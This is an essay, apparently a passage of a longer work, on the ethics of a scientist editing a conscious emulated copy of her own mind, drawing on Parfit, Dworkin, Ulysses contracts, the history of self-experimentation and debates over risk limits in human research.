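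A directive would be more useful once the edit is done. Suppose the copy agrees to the edit and writes on Wednesday evening, "If this leaves me unable to do science, stop me and restart the backup." The edit goes wrong. On Friday the copy cannot follow an argument, but it likes listening to music and asks Mara to leave it alone. This is close to the dementia case, and here the copy itself wrote the directive.

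Dworkin would follow the written instruction if the edited copy could no longer act from any conviction or sense of self. Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks instead that a confused patient who still values something, such as her family ties, keeps her authority over how people treat her, even if she needs help to act on what she values. *Advance decisions in dementia* also criticizes Dworkin and argues that patients with dementia keep some right to make choices in the present, because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) think that prior wishes may become obsolete when an illness has greatly changed someone's psychology.

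Dworkin's critics have a stronger case with the copy than with the hospital patient. Doctors cannot respect both the woman who dreaded dementia and the woman who likes gardening, because the two share one life. Mara doesn't face that choice, because she can let the edited copy keep its music and start the backup on another machine.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting a backup, an earlier saved state of a mind, review what a change had done and then approve or veto it. This would guard against an edit that makes the copy like being edited, since a copy restarted from the backup would not have acquired that liking. Mara could introduce an unedited copy to the edited one and ask whether it would accept the same change. Its answer would be a very good guide to future edits, but it would come too late to count as consent for the copy already edited. If that copy was competent and content,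 a veto from its earlier self would raise Dresser's objection again.

### Binding oneself against a later refusal

Some advance agreements, which ethicists call *Ulysses contracts*, are meant to hold even when the person later objects. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Parfit points out that before anesthetics, people freely consented to coercion during painful surgery. They knew they would scream at the surgeon to stop and did not want him to listen.

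Mara might say that Monday's form is her version of the rope, and that if the copy refuses on Wednesday, it is merely losing its nerve. But Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explained why such agreements hold. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give her cigarettes, her begging cannot release the friend, because addiction clouds her judgment. Extreme pain, stress and temptation can do the same. Most of us think that someone whose judgment is clear can always release others from their promises to her, whatever those promises said. Parfit compared this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard later orders; if he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

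On Wednesday the copy is calm. It may be afraid of the edit, as any sensible person would be. It also knows that it is the one in the computer, a relevant fact that Mara did not know when she signed. A Ulysses contract is meant to protect a better-informed decision from a worse one, and here the later decision is better informed.

Parfit also described a case where a later self's sound judgment might not be enough to release someone from a promise made to the earlier self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her, and asks her to regard the man who begs as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought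 she might plausibly believe that he cannot release her from the promise, since she made it to the young man she married.

Mara's technician might say that his loyalty is to Monday's Mara and not to the copy, but his case is much weaker than that of the Russian's wife. The Russian changed over many years, while the copy's ideals and character are almost exactly what Mara's were on Monday, so its refusal is the best evidence anyone has of what she would say in its place. The Russian was also giving away land rather than a later self's mind.

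If the technician insists that the copy is a different person, he makes things worse. Parfit noticed that a promise can easily cover the later selves of the person who receives it. Someone can promise to help you and all of your later selves, for example. It is less clear that a promise can bind the later selves of the person who makes it, because it is plausible that I can commit only myself. So either the copy is close enough to Mara to withdraw her signature, or it is too distant for her to have signed for it.

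A Ulysses contract could have a limited use on Thursday. Suppose reversing the edit halfway through would do more damage than finishing it, and everyone expects a minute of panic in the middle. The copy could ask Mara beforehand to ignore what it says during that minute. The copy would then be in the same position as the surgical patient, but only if it made the request itself.

### Parents and committees

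A copy that nobody has started yet cannot consent, just as nobody can consent to being born. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues that somebody therefore has to decide on the newcomer's behalf. Parents do this for a human baby, and may even agree to experimental treatment. An ethics committee or a guardian could do it for a "mindclone," her word for a conscious software copy of a person.

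Rothblatt would have the committee proceed in stages. Engineers would first build the reasoning, feelings and memories as separate modules, and she believes there is no self to suffer until somebody connects them. The committee would then permit a partial connection for a very short time, check for pain or fear, and allow a little more. Engineers would put a mind in distress to sleep at once. This approach would work less well for an emulation, because the scan produces a complete mind. Mara could keep its first run short, but she could not start by running only a small part of it.

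Rothblatt also requires that anyone who consents for a patient have the patient's best interests in mind and not care mainly about the experiment's success. Mara fails this test because she wants to know whether the edit works. A parent who enrolled a healthy baby in her own risky study would also fail. A committee could pass the test, but it would still have no authority over the edit. A proxy can agree to start the copy, but once the copy wakes up, it is a competent adult and no one has a reason to decide on its behalf.

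Rothblatt's other answer would make proxies unnecessary. She believes that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's request is all the consent anyone needs. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery, writing that "it is our minds that we are changing." The comparison fails for Mara because a surgery patient gets the new face she authorized, whereas Mara keeps her old mind and the copy gets the edited one. Rothblatt replies that any pain happens to an existing soul who now lives in both brain and software, but even then, half of that soul can refuse while the other half consents. She is also discussing permission to wake a mindclone, and she never says that the original may go on to alter it.

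### Whether anyone can consent for her later self

All these comparisons assume that a person can at least consent to what will happen to herself, but Parfit gave a reason to doubt this. He described a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years and hardly caring. The boy regards the old man he will become much as he regards his friends' aged parents. Parfit wrote that future selves are like future generations because they do not exist yet and cannot defend themselves. He concluded that great imprudence is immoral rather than irrational, since we may not inflict on our later selves a harm that we may not inflict on others.

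In his London Review of Books review of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Bernard Williams teased that "feckless readers" who had enjoyed Parfit's attack on self-interest would be disappointed to find prudence coming back as a moral duty.

If Parfit is right, the physicians were consenting partly on behalf of someone else. When Golding stopped eating folate, he was imposing anemia on a man who would exist a year and a half later. Taken strictly, the principle would apply to every consent to a future risk, and a patient could hardly agree to chemotherapy.

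Parfit denied only that autonomy includes a right to impose great harm on oneself "for no good reason," which leaves room for chemotherapy and perhaps for Golding. His comparison of a future self to another person is most convincing when the psychological connections between the earlier and later selves have weakened, as they may over fifty years, but Golding at 59 was much the same man as at 58. So ordinary consent is still valid, though less final than defenders of self-experimentation tend to assume. It carries less weight the more remote the later self is from the one who consented, and the less that later self stands to gain in return for the harm.

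Mara does well by the first of these measures, because on Wednesday the copy is about as close to Monday's Mara as Mara herself is. Parfit's principle therefore gives her no special reason to doubt that she could speak for the copy. She does badly by the second. Parfit asks whether we may impose a hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits, because there is at least no unfairness if the child himself does. Golding recovered from the illness his diet caused and published the paper, but in Mara's case she will publish the paper while the copy may never recover.

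Both Parfit's principle and the practice of consent allow people to do things to others who have agreed. The boy who smokes can't ask the old man he will become whether he agrees. Advance consent stands in for an answer that nobody can get yet, and people have to rely on it for most of what they do to their later selves. Mara has to rely on it only until Wednesday, when she can get an answer.

There are good reasons for the classic limits on what even a willing person can sign away. In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) notes that John Stuart Mill and others objected to selling oneself into slavery because of the value of freedom, whereas Sneddon treats freedom as a means rather than a central value in itself. On either account, a slave who wants to leave ten years later has a claim to be heard, as does the person who signed. If Monday's form allowed Mara to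 edit the copy even if the copy objected on Wednesday, the copy would be in the slave's position after two days instead of ten years.

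## Whether an original who stays unharmed has experimented on herself

Suppose Mara asks her copy on Wednesday, and it agrees to the edit knowing that it may refuse. That would resolve most of the objections about consent. But Mara also claimed to be experimenting on herself, as Forssmann did when he pushed a catheter into his own heart, and on Thursday evening her own brain will still be unedited.

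Self-experimenters might have earned their moral standing by bearing the harm, by accepting a real chance of it, or by being willing to bear it. Jesse Lazear, who died of yellow fever in Cuba, did all three, so we can't tell from his case which mattered, but we can look at other cases in which people did only some of these things.

### Harm, danger and willingness

Of the scientists who drank cholera bacteria in 1892, Rudolf Emmerich fell ill and Élie Metchnikoff had no symptoms. Both men decided to drink before anyone knew the outcome, so whatever entitled them to do so must already have been true and could not depend on whether they were later harmed. If it did, Emmerich would have had more right to drink the bacteria than Metchnikoff. Actual harm does affect what other people owe the sufferer afterward.

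A real chance of harm explains more, since both men accepted one. It also fits Barry Marshall, who had only minor symptoms after drinking bacteria. But courage depends on the danger a person believes he faces. If an assistant had secretly replaced Marshall's culture with plain broth, he would have been safe but just as brave.

Other scientists have emphasized willingness. Jonas Salk, whom Hurley lists among the researchers who tried their own polio vaccines, said, "You wouldn't do unto others that which you wouldn't do unto yourself." *Autoexperimentation*, an encyclopedia entry by Teodoro Forcht Dagi (1995) that John K. Davis later revised, quotes a "golden rule" from the physician George Pickering. Pickering wrote that a researcher who is not prepared to undergo a procedure should not do the experiment. He went beyond willingness, though, when he called an experiment "probably justifiable"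 if the researcher was prepared to undergo it and actually did.

The second condition is useful because people can easily say they are willing. In 1997 an association of AIDS physicians announced that many of its members had agreed to be subjects in trials of a vaccine made from live, weakened HIV. According to the same entry, more than 270 physicians and others had volunteered by March 1998, but the trials had still not begun in early 2003. The volunteers may have been sincere, and signing up took some courage, but none of them ran any risk from the vaccine during those five years.

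Mara's position is weaker still. She may sincerely say that she would take the edit, but she has arranged the study so that she won't have to. Her willingness could reassure the copy that she thinks the risk is reasonable, but it can't replace the copy's own willingness.

### What a coin toss would change

Suppose the edit carries a 10 percent chance of lasting harm, and surgeons could make the equivalent change in Mara's living brain. If the edit always goes to the copy, the copy's risk is 10 percent and Mara's is zero.

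Now suppose that once the copy is awake, she and Mara toss a fair coin to decide who gets the edit. The edit has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm, so each of them faces a 5 percent risk. The expected number of people harmed is 0.1 with or without the toss, so someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to prefer it. But the toss puts Mara in danger from her own experiment for the first time.

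Mara may object that she doesn't need a coin, because the scan was already a gamble. On Monday, she says, she did not know whether she would wake in the laboratory or in the computer. She had a 50 percent chance of waking as the copy, and so a 5 percent chance of harm, and she was lucky. The copy in Karnofsky's hotel room, who says "I guess I just pictured myself as the permanent one," sounds like someone who took that gamble and lost.

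### Whether the scan was a gamble

Philosophers of physics have debated a very similar claim. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe with its own version of the observer. An observer who believes this knows before a measurement that she will divide and what each successor will see, but it is unclear whether she can still be uncertain about what she herself will see. Greaves (2003) points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that the same question arises for someone about to undergo ordinary brain fission, so it applies to Mara too.

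Simon Saunders has argued that she should be uncertain which successor she will become. As Greaves reports his argument, she could expect nothing, expect to be both successors, or expect to be one of them without knowing which. She should not expect nothing, because surviving twice is not oblivion. She cannot expect to be both, because the successors do not share a mind and nobody knows what it would be to anticipate two incompatible experiences at once. The remaining option is to expect to be one of them without knowing which. *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* describes a similar view, that because people ordinarily expect to become their future selves, someone with several future selves should expect to become one of them.

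Greaves replies that Mara has nothing left to be uncertain about. She will wake in the laboratory and in the computer, and she should expect each, though not both together. Greaves and Saunders agree that no further fact makes one successor the real continuation. They disagree about expectation, which Saunders treats as imagining an experience from the inside and Greaves ties to what a person knows will happen to her. Someone who believed in souls would have a fact to be uncertain about, which is where her soul would go. But she would have no particular reason to put the odds at 50 percent, since a soul might well stay with the brain.

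Classical physics, as it stands, doesn't predict the chance of waking as a particular copy either, Jones and Müller (2024) conclude in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*. They imagine a machine that duplicates a woman named Freya while she sleeps. One Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. Whether Freya's own chance of seeing green was 3, 50 or 99 percent, an outside observer will find one Freya in each room, so observing the rooms can't rule out any of these numbers.

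Repeating the scan would not help. The participant in *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* who expected to get up from the couch added that after many scans there would always be one version of him who had got up every time. If Mara is the version of herself who got up every time, her record may convince her that she is safe, but one version was certain to have that record.

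Copying a person can also change the odds she should assign to a coin toss. Jones and Müller use the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that someone who could be any of several identical copies should divide her confidence equally among them. Suppose that copies of Freya and her friend Wigner are asleep in each of 100 laboratories. A fair coin is tossed in each laboratory, and if it lands heads, a machine makes a second Freya. About 100 Freyas will wake in laboratories where the coin landed heads and about 50 where it landed tails, so each Freya should think tails has a probability of one-third. Each Wigner should still think it is one-half. If a ticket costs 66 cents and pays a dollar on heads, Freya should therefore buy it, but Wigner should not.

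This principle gives an odd measure of the risk Mara has taken. If she starts one copy to edit and 98 to leave alone, 100 people will wake, including her. Monday's Mara then has a 1 percent chance of being the edited one and a 0.1 percent chance of harm, although the edited copy still faces a 10 percent risk. If she starts ten copies and edits them all, her chance of harm rises to about 9 percent, so she could claim to have shared more of the danger by endangering more people. An ethics committee, which like Wigner is outside the duplication, would see ten copies each facing a 10 percent risk and an original facing none.

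Greaves does accept a kind of uncertainty that begins after the scan. When the copy and the original first wake, before either opens her eyes, neither knows which she is. Mara could prolong that uncertainty by wearing a headset that showed her the copy's virtual room. If she and the copy each agreed to the edit then, each would be accepting what looked to her like a 5 percent chance of harm. Mara could then fairly compare herself to Pettenkofer, who may have been immune to cholera without knowing it. But in her actual plan, she decided on Monday, without a headset. The copy should also get to decide again once it learns that it is the copy.

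Greaves thinks that someone about to divide needs no uncertainty to take the outcome seriously, because she has reason to care about each of her successors. Wallace (2007) similarly argues in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* that if it is rational to care about a single future self, it seems no less rational to care about several. So Monday's Mara had something at stake in what happened to the copy. But that doesn't show that she experimented on herself, because people often have something at stake when they put somebody else in danger.

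### A twin, a commander and a parent

Suppose Mara and an identical twin, both neuroscientists, design a study together, and one drinks the drug while the other takes notes. Only the twin who drinks it has experimented on herself, even though her sister has the same genes, helped plan the study, and may learn a good deal about her own body from the result. Mara and her copy are more alike than any twins because they share their memories up to the scan. This greater likeness makes the copy's result more informative about Mara, but it puts Mara in no more danger than the sister who takes notes.

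A commander who sends volunteers on a dangerous patrol is not necessarily wrong to stay behind, since he may have to direct the operation. Mara has a similar excuse, because somebody has to watch the edited copy and be able to stop the study. But the commander is still responsible for sending others, and he cannot defend the mission by saying he risked only his own life. Walter Reed is the nearest case in medicine. MDDUS's *DIY research*, from a British organization that defends doctors in legal disputes, says that when lawyers at Nuremberg cited Reed's yellow fever experiments, they conveniently overlooked that he was never a subject.

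A parent who enrolls a child in a trial may suffer terribly if it goes wrong, perhaps more than if he had been the subject. Mara might feel the same about her copy, though the copy, unlike the child, can decide for itself. Her grief would be a real harm from her own experiment, but it would not make the copy's injury any less bad. If she cared less about the copy, she would suffer less, but nobody would think this made the copy's risk easier to justify.

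### Ways to put the original at risk

If Mara wants to share the danger, she has to change the experiment. She could toss the coin, or promise to take the same edit after the copy. With a 10 percent chance of harm from each edit, the risks would be:

| Arrangement | Mara's risk | Copy's risk | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy always gets the edit | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| A fair draw after waking | 5% | 5% | 0.10 |
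| Mara takes the edit next, whatever happens | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Mara takes it next only if the copy stays well | 0–9% | 10% | 0.10–0.19 |

The draw halves the copy's risk without increasing the expected harm. It also gives Mara a selfish reason to check the edit beforehand, which reflects the old argument that researchers are less reckless when they share the risk. She might notice ordinary burdens as well as dangers. Dresser had written about research ethics for three decades before she learned that a cancer trial can delay the start of treatment. She learned this only when she had to decide whether to join one herself (*The Value of Role Reversal*, 2013).

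The draw puts Mara at risk only if she would go through with the experiment after losing. Research subjects may withdraw, so she could lose the toss and change her mind. If she always would, her risk is zero. The study needs a rule that if either of them loses and withdraws, it ends without the other taking her place. Even an honest draw makes Mara a self-experimenter only if she loses. If she wins, she is like a man who drew lots with a colleague over who would drink cholera bacteria, and won. He accepted a real risk by drawing, but the experiment was done on his colleague.

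A promise to go next would satisfy Pickering if Mara kept it, and it would give her first-hand knowledge of the edit. But she and her copy have almost the same brain. If the edit harms the copy, it would probably harm her too, and no committee should let her go ahead just to keep her word. If the copy stays well, the edit is probably safe for her, and her risk falls toward the bottom of the range in the table. It would reach 9 percent only if harm struck each of them independently. In practice, she would keep the promise only after the copy had tested the edit for her and shown that it was probably safe.

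She could also pay the copy's later costs. *What is Probability?* notes that someone about to divide who wants to provide for her successors has to allocate resources among them, which means giving each some weight. Before the edit, Mara could set aside money for computing time, care and a decent retirement. If looking after a damaged copy would cost a million dollars, a 10 percent risk gives her an expected cost of $100,000, which may make her take the risk more seriously. The copy would then not depend on her goodwill, and it would need this protection even if she had also offered to toss a coin. But paying would not make her bear the copy's confusion or fear, and a rich researcher might hardly notice the expense.

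### Credit, compensation and blame

The woman and the copy both remember designing the study, so on Wednesday they have equal claims to credit for the design. The woman then carries out the edit and analyzes the results, while the copy undergoes the edit and reports what it is like. Being a subject does not usually make someone an author, but helping to design the study can. They should agree on the list of authors before Thursday, because the edit may leave the copy unable to read the manuscript. Gandevia's test for a self-experimenter requires a subject who is also an author, so if both are listed, the copy will pass and the woman, who is only an author, will not.

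Mara also owes the copy thanks. *Beyond voluntary consent* (Fethe, 1993) discusses Hans Jonas's view that nobody has a duty to volunteer for medical experiments except in widespread medical emergencies. If Jonas was right, the copy has given Mara something it did not owe her, even though it remembers Monday's enthusiasm.

Compensation is more complicated because Mara and her copy share a financial past. Reed's contract doubled the payment to volunteers who caught yellow fever, and that money clearly belonged to the army until it was paid. The copy, however, remembers earning the money in Mara's savings account. If she gives it half as compensation, it could reply that half was already its own. They should therefore divide the savings first, as they would have to even if she never edited anyone. Any payment for risk or injury should then be made separately, by Mara or her institution.

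Suppose the edit fails because of a mistake in Monday's design. Mara and the copy both remember making the mistake, and the copy may well blame itself. But under the Declaration of Helsinki, a researcher's responsibility for a subject never passes to the subject, so even if the copy admits its part in the bad design, the duty to protect it still belongs to Mara, who made the edit and could have stopped.

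Praise for courage depends on what each of them believed. If Monday's Mara thought she might wake as the copy, she was brave to enter the scanner, even if Greaves is right that there was no such chance. The woman and the copy can both take pride in that. For the same reason, Marshall would have been brave to drink the broth. If Mara was sure she would go home, the scan took no particular courage. On Wednesday the copy knows it will get the edit and agrees anyway, which takes courage, and the credit for that belongs to the copy.

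Newspapers might still praise the woman rather than her copy. *Self-Experiment Rebooted. Historical and Ethical notes* warns that myths about heroic self-experimenters can distort debate about the practice, and a story about a scientist who edited her own mind would be attractive. The US Army named its best-known hospital after Walter Reed, although he never let mosquitoes bite him for the experiments in which Lazear died.

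## How much risk a willing volunteer may accept

Suppose Mara's copy gives free and fully informed consent to the edit, which has a 10 percent chance of causing lasting harm. An ethics committee might still refuse because it believes in a risk ceiling, a limit on how much risk any volunteer should take for science.

Research rules give the committee little help in deciding where a ceiling on risk would be. Miller and Joffe (2009), in *Limits to research risks*, point out that the Common Rule requires researchers to avoid unnecessary risks and to keep the rest reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It sets no maximum risk for competent adults. Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code does not specify how likely death or disability must be for its ban to apply.

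International guidance is inconsistent. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) quotes 2016 guidelines under which some risks "cannot be justified" even when the research is valuable and adults consent. In 2021 the World Health Organization ruled out infection studies that pose serious or irreversible harm. Its later draft guidance for emergencies sets no such limit, and one of its criteria is whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

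### Where consent might run out

Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, use an example to defend a limit on the risk volunteers may accept. Ten competent adults join a study that has a 50 percent chance of killing each of them and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong, even with the volunteers' consent.

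They explain this by how consent works. A host who invites a guest in gives up her right to keep him out, which makes it permissible for him to enter. Segal and Wendler argue that this power has limits. A person can't, by consenting, make it permissible for others to enslave her or to play Russian roulette with a gun at her head. One possible reason is that people make mistakes about their own interests, so a power to authorize anything would do them more harm than good. Another is that respecting someone includes taking seriously her interest in staying alive and unhurt.

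Neither reason sets a numerical limit on risk, and Segal and Wendler do not claim otherwise. They judge each case separately. For example, they think healthy people can consent to a kidney biopsy for research because its estimated risk of death is broadly comparable to that of donating a kidney. Critics who see nothing wrong with the ten-person study will not accept their starting point, but such critics are probably few.

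A ceiling of this kind limits what other people may do to a volunteer, which is a problem for the precedent argument. Golding cooked and ate his own rice, so his consent did not have to make anyone else's action permissible. The copy's consent does, because Mara performs the edit. Someone could therefore accept the ceiling and allow Golding's experiment but not Mara's. Mara might try to avoid this by letting the copy edit itself. But she would still supply the computer, the software and much of the plan, so she would share responsibility for the result, just as someone who loads a revolver and hands it over does.

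Investigators also have a duty not to harm people. *The First- and Second-Order Ethical Reasons Approach* (Battisti, Capulli and Picozzi, 2024) treats a conflict with this duty as a first-order reason against infecting volunteers on purpose. It treats difficulties with consent and public trust as second-order reasons, which guide how researchers should run such trials if the first objection does not apply. A surgeon may refuse an operation that a patient wants because the surgeon would be the one doing the damage. Mara wants the result, so she is unlikely to refuse on those grounds, and a committee may have to refuse for her.

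Miller and Joffe reject a fixed limit on risk but take public trust seriously. They mention Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene transfer trial, Ellen Roche, who died in an asthma experiment, and several healthy volunteers in Britain who had severe immune reactions to a new drug. They infer from the strong public reaction that people do not generally think research is worth risking a life. They add that the public may be mistaken, but researchers would be foolish to ignore its view because they depend on its support.

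Segal and Wendler object that this view makes the wrong depend on whether the public finds out. The same risk would become acceptable in a secret trial, or during a war that distracted the public. Mara's experiment would be unusually easy to keep secret, because if the copy were harmed, Mara would still be there and nobody would report a missing person. A limit on risk that rested only on public trust would therefore protect the copy least when the experiment was secret, which is when the copy would most need protection.

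### Whether volunteers should decide for themselves

Shaw (2014), in *The right to participate in high-risk research*, argues that review boards should never reject a study for being too risky, but should make sure volunteers understand the risks and any benefits and then let them choose. Eyal (2020), in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?*, argues that no risk is too great if the study is valuable enough. The blog post *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) takes a similar view, but requires the social value of the information to outweigh the risk.

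That requirement matters a great deal in Mara's case. Under Shaw's rule, the committee would explain the 10 percent risk and the copy would decide whether the knowledge was worth it. If the risk must also be proportionate, the committee has to judge whether the knowledge is worth it too, and it could turn Mara down even if it didn't believe in a maximum acceptable risk. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues observe that a strict libertarian would object even to this, because the committee would be overruling the volunteer's judgment to protect her.

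Robert Steel thinks that even a very unfavorable balance of risks can be acceptable if the study's goals and its choice of subjects reflect the volunteers' own values. A researcher's copy meets this condition better than almost any recruit could, because it remembers choosing the study's goals.

*On the Alleged Right to Participate in High‐Risk Research* replies that the right Shaw describes is ill-founded. One difficulty is that a volunteer needs somebody to run the experiment, and a right to take risks does not obviously include a right to other people's help. In *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, Quigley (2024) concedes that withholding help is not the same as blocking a choice. But he argues that medical institutions have reason to promote public health, so they are being paternalistic if they refuse for the volunteer's sake. This seems right about a hospital that turns away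 volunteers for a promising vaccine trial, but less convincing about a technician who simply does not want to damage a mind.

Miller and Joffe think any maximum risk set in advance would be arbitrary. They consider Walter Reed's experiments, which exposed people to a disease with no treatment and an estimated death rate of 10 to 60 percent, and suggest that comparable risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency. Their main reason for caution is that researchers usually know a study's risks much better than its benefits. Medical research as a whole has done enormous good, but any single study may find nothing, or nothing usable. "We don't have a definite answer," Miller acknowledged in *Should IRB role include risk-benefit analysis?* (2009).

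### Kidney donors, soldiers and climbers

People who want a numerical limit on risk usually look for a risk that society already accepts. Living organ donors are a popular comparison because they also let professionals hurt them for somebody else's benefit. Segal and Wendler estimate the risk of dying from a kidney donation at roughly 3 to 6 in 10,000. Mara's 10 percent risk is more than 150 times as large, though it is a risk of lasting harm, which may be less bad than death.

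Miller and Joffe test the comparison by imagining healthy people who donate a kidney, or part of a lung or liver, to a laboratory. Scientists study the organ to improve transplants and then throw it away. Most committees would hesitate to approve this, even though the risk to the donor is the same as in an ordinary donation. Miller and Joffe think the hesitation is reasonable because a transplant will very probably help a particular patient, while the laboratory study might help nobody. Like the laboratory's donor, the copy would take a risk for a much less certain benefit than a transplant offers, and its risk would be much larger than a kidney donor's.

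Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues give a figure of 37.6 deaths per 100,000 military personnel per year, which makes a year's service about as dangerous as donating a kidney, and longer service more dangerous. Some soldiers face much more risk than the average, since an army can send a volunteer into a battle he will probably not survive. Quigley, who had volunteered for COVID-19 infection trials, asks, "if soldiers can be heroes, why can't research volunteers?" He argues that if military service is a fair comparison, there is essentially no upper limit on research risk.

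One answer is that an accepted risk may still be unjustified. Miller and Joffe make this point about all such comparisons. Someone who thinks armies are too careless with soldiers' lives will not want laboratories to copy them. Even when a soldier's risk is justified, the reason may be that his country needs defending. Quigley can reply that a vaccine may also save a country from disaster, which is a good reply for a trial in a pandemic. But leaving the working memory of Mara's copy unchanged will not cause a disaster.

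Climbers take large risks for no one's benefit but their own, and most people think they should be free to. Segal and Wendler accept this because some climbers find great meaning in the sport that no safer activity would give them. They say research volunteers usually want to help others and can find safer ways to do it. The copy might answer that it is more like the climber, since it remembers devoting its working life to this question. That is a fair reason to let it take some risk. But the researchers around the copy are studying what happens if it is harmed, which is not normally true of a climber's friends.

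### What infection trials can justify

Challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose, show how much risk committees accept in practice. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021, with more than 15,000 participants. Researchers reported 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. These trials have been safe partly because investigators choose young, healthy volunteers, weakened strains and diseases they can treat.

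A ceiling based on this record would be very low and would exclude some trials that people now want to run. Researchers have begun to consider trials with infections that can become chronic or that lack a very effective treatment, such as hepatitis B and dengue. The ethicist David Resnik's proposal would allow such trials to carry up to a 1 percent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find his derivation rather opaque. They note that 1 percent is close to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, but that the risk of an ordinary car journey is at most about 1 in 300,000. Anyone who appeals to the risks of daily life therefore has to specify whether they mean the risk over a day or over a lifetime.

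Estimates of risk can also change quickly. In 2021 the advocacy group 1Day Sooner put the risk of death in a COVID-19 challenge trial at about 1 in 10,000 for healthy volunteers. By 2025, Eyal and Wendler put it at roughly 1 in 540,000 because the virus had become far less lethal. They argued that such a trial would now count as minimal risk. Eyal rejects ceilings on risk and Wendler defends them, so their agreement suggests that the dispute matters little for safe trials.

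Williams and colleagues propose that in dangerous trials the required benefit should rise faster than the risk. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, their formula requires benefits at least equal to the expected harm in a low-risk study, and 1,000 times the expected harm when each participant has a 1 percent risk of death. Above that, the multiplier grows with the square of the risk, so at 10 percent it is 100,000. If a committee treated lasting harm to Mara's copy as seriously as death, a 10 percent risk would count as a tenth of a death, and the expected benefit would have to equal saving 10,000 lives. Williams and colleagues offered the formula to stimulate discussion, and the exact multipliers are hard to defend. But anyone who thinks high risks need much stronger reasons than low ones will still expect a very strong justification from Mara.

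A committee could also consult the public. In a British study that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe, experts on challenge trials were more willing than other citizens, at every level of risk, to let volunteers take part. The experts may have understood the safeguards better, or they may have been too fond of the method. Mara, her copy and her colleagues are all experts, so a committee should not take their agreement as proof that the risk is reasonable.

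### Four questions about Mara's edit

Julian Savulescu proposed a test for reasonable risk in 1998, and in *Self-censorship* he and his co-authors adapted it to self-experiments. It consists of four questions:

1. What is the known risk to the subject, and how large is it on the evidence available beforehand?
2. Is the risk as small as possible, or could the experimenter reduce it in some other way?
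3. Could further research give a better estimate of the risk to this particular subject, without jeopardizing the subject's chance to benefit?
4. Are the possible benefits, to the subject's health and to science, worth the risk?

Mara's 10 percent risk has so far been an assumption, and the first person to edit a human emulation would have no such figure. She could try the edit on emulated mice, but even 30 unharmed mice in a row would not establish that it was safe. If the edit harmed 10 percent of mice, 30 in a row would still come through unharmed about 4 percent of the time, and tests on mice cannot show whether an edit damages a sense of humor or a love of mathematics.

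Mara does better on the second question. She can make a small edit before a large one, run the copy for a minute at a time, pause it at the first sign of distress and keep a way to reverse the change. Golding could not have stopped his anemia overnight. If Mara skips these precautions and makes the full edit at once, she has not made the risk as small as possible, and the copy's consent does not excuse her.

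On the third question, Mara's case differs from that of Beata Halassy, the virologist who treated her own breast cancer. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu point out that more research might have delayed Halassy's treatment while the tumor grew. Mara's copy is healthy, so it loses nothing by waiting for better evidence. But the best way to learn what an edit will do to that copy is to start another from the same backup and edit that one first. The second copy would then face the risk the first avoided. To get better evidence without moving the risk to somebody else, Mara would have to work up from simpler emulations and very small edits.

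Halassy had a life-threatening disease and few other treatments, whereas the copy might gain only a better working memory. That benefit is hardly worth a 10 percent risk of lasting harm. Most of the justification would have to come from the scientific value of the experiment, which would study only one mind. So the edit fails the test at that level of risk. A small, reversible edit supported by good animal evidence might pass.

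### What a backup restores

Mara could object that all these comparisons involve people with only one life. Anders Sandberg, who published *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), considered how backups might change what a volunteer may accept. Live Science reported that it remains an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments if the suffering copy will be deleted and replaced with a backup. Current views of self-experimentation rule this out, holding that some things are never acceptable for science. But Sandberg noted that opinions about how much suffering and risk is acceptable have changed over time.

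He argued that death is bad mainly because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. An emulation could instead have a "partial death," in which it is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. Suppose a technician saves the copy at noon on Thursday, the edit destroys it at one o'clock, and the technician restarts the noon version on Friday. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, the copy has lost an hour of its life, much like a person who cannot remember the hour before a concussion.

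How much of the copy dies depends on the age of the backup. If the copy lives for ten years after Thursday and then restarts from the noon file, it loses ten years of friendships, work and changes of mind. A backup also restores nothing unless somebody runs it, so before a lethal experiment Mara would have to guarantee the restart and set aside the money for it.

Restoring a backup cannot undo suffering that has already happened. If a copy is terrified from noon until one, deleting it ends the terror, and the restarted copy won't remember it, but the hour of terror still happened. Similarly, surgeons would still need to use anesthetics even if a drug could erase a patient's memory of the operation and the patient felt fine the next morning.

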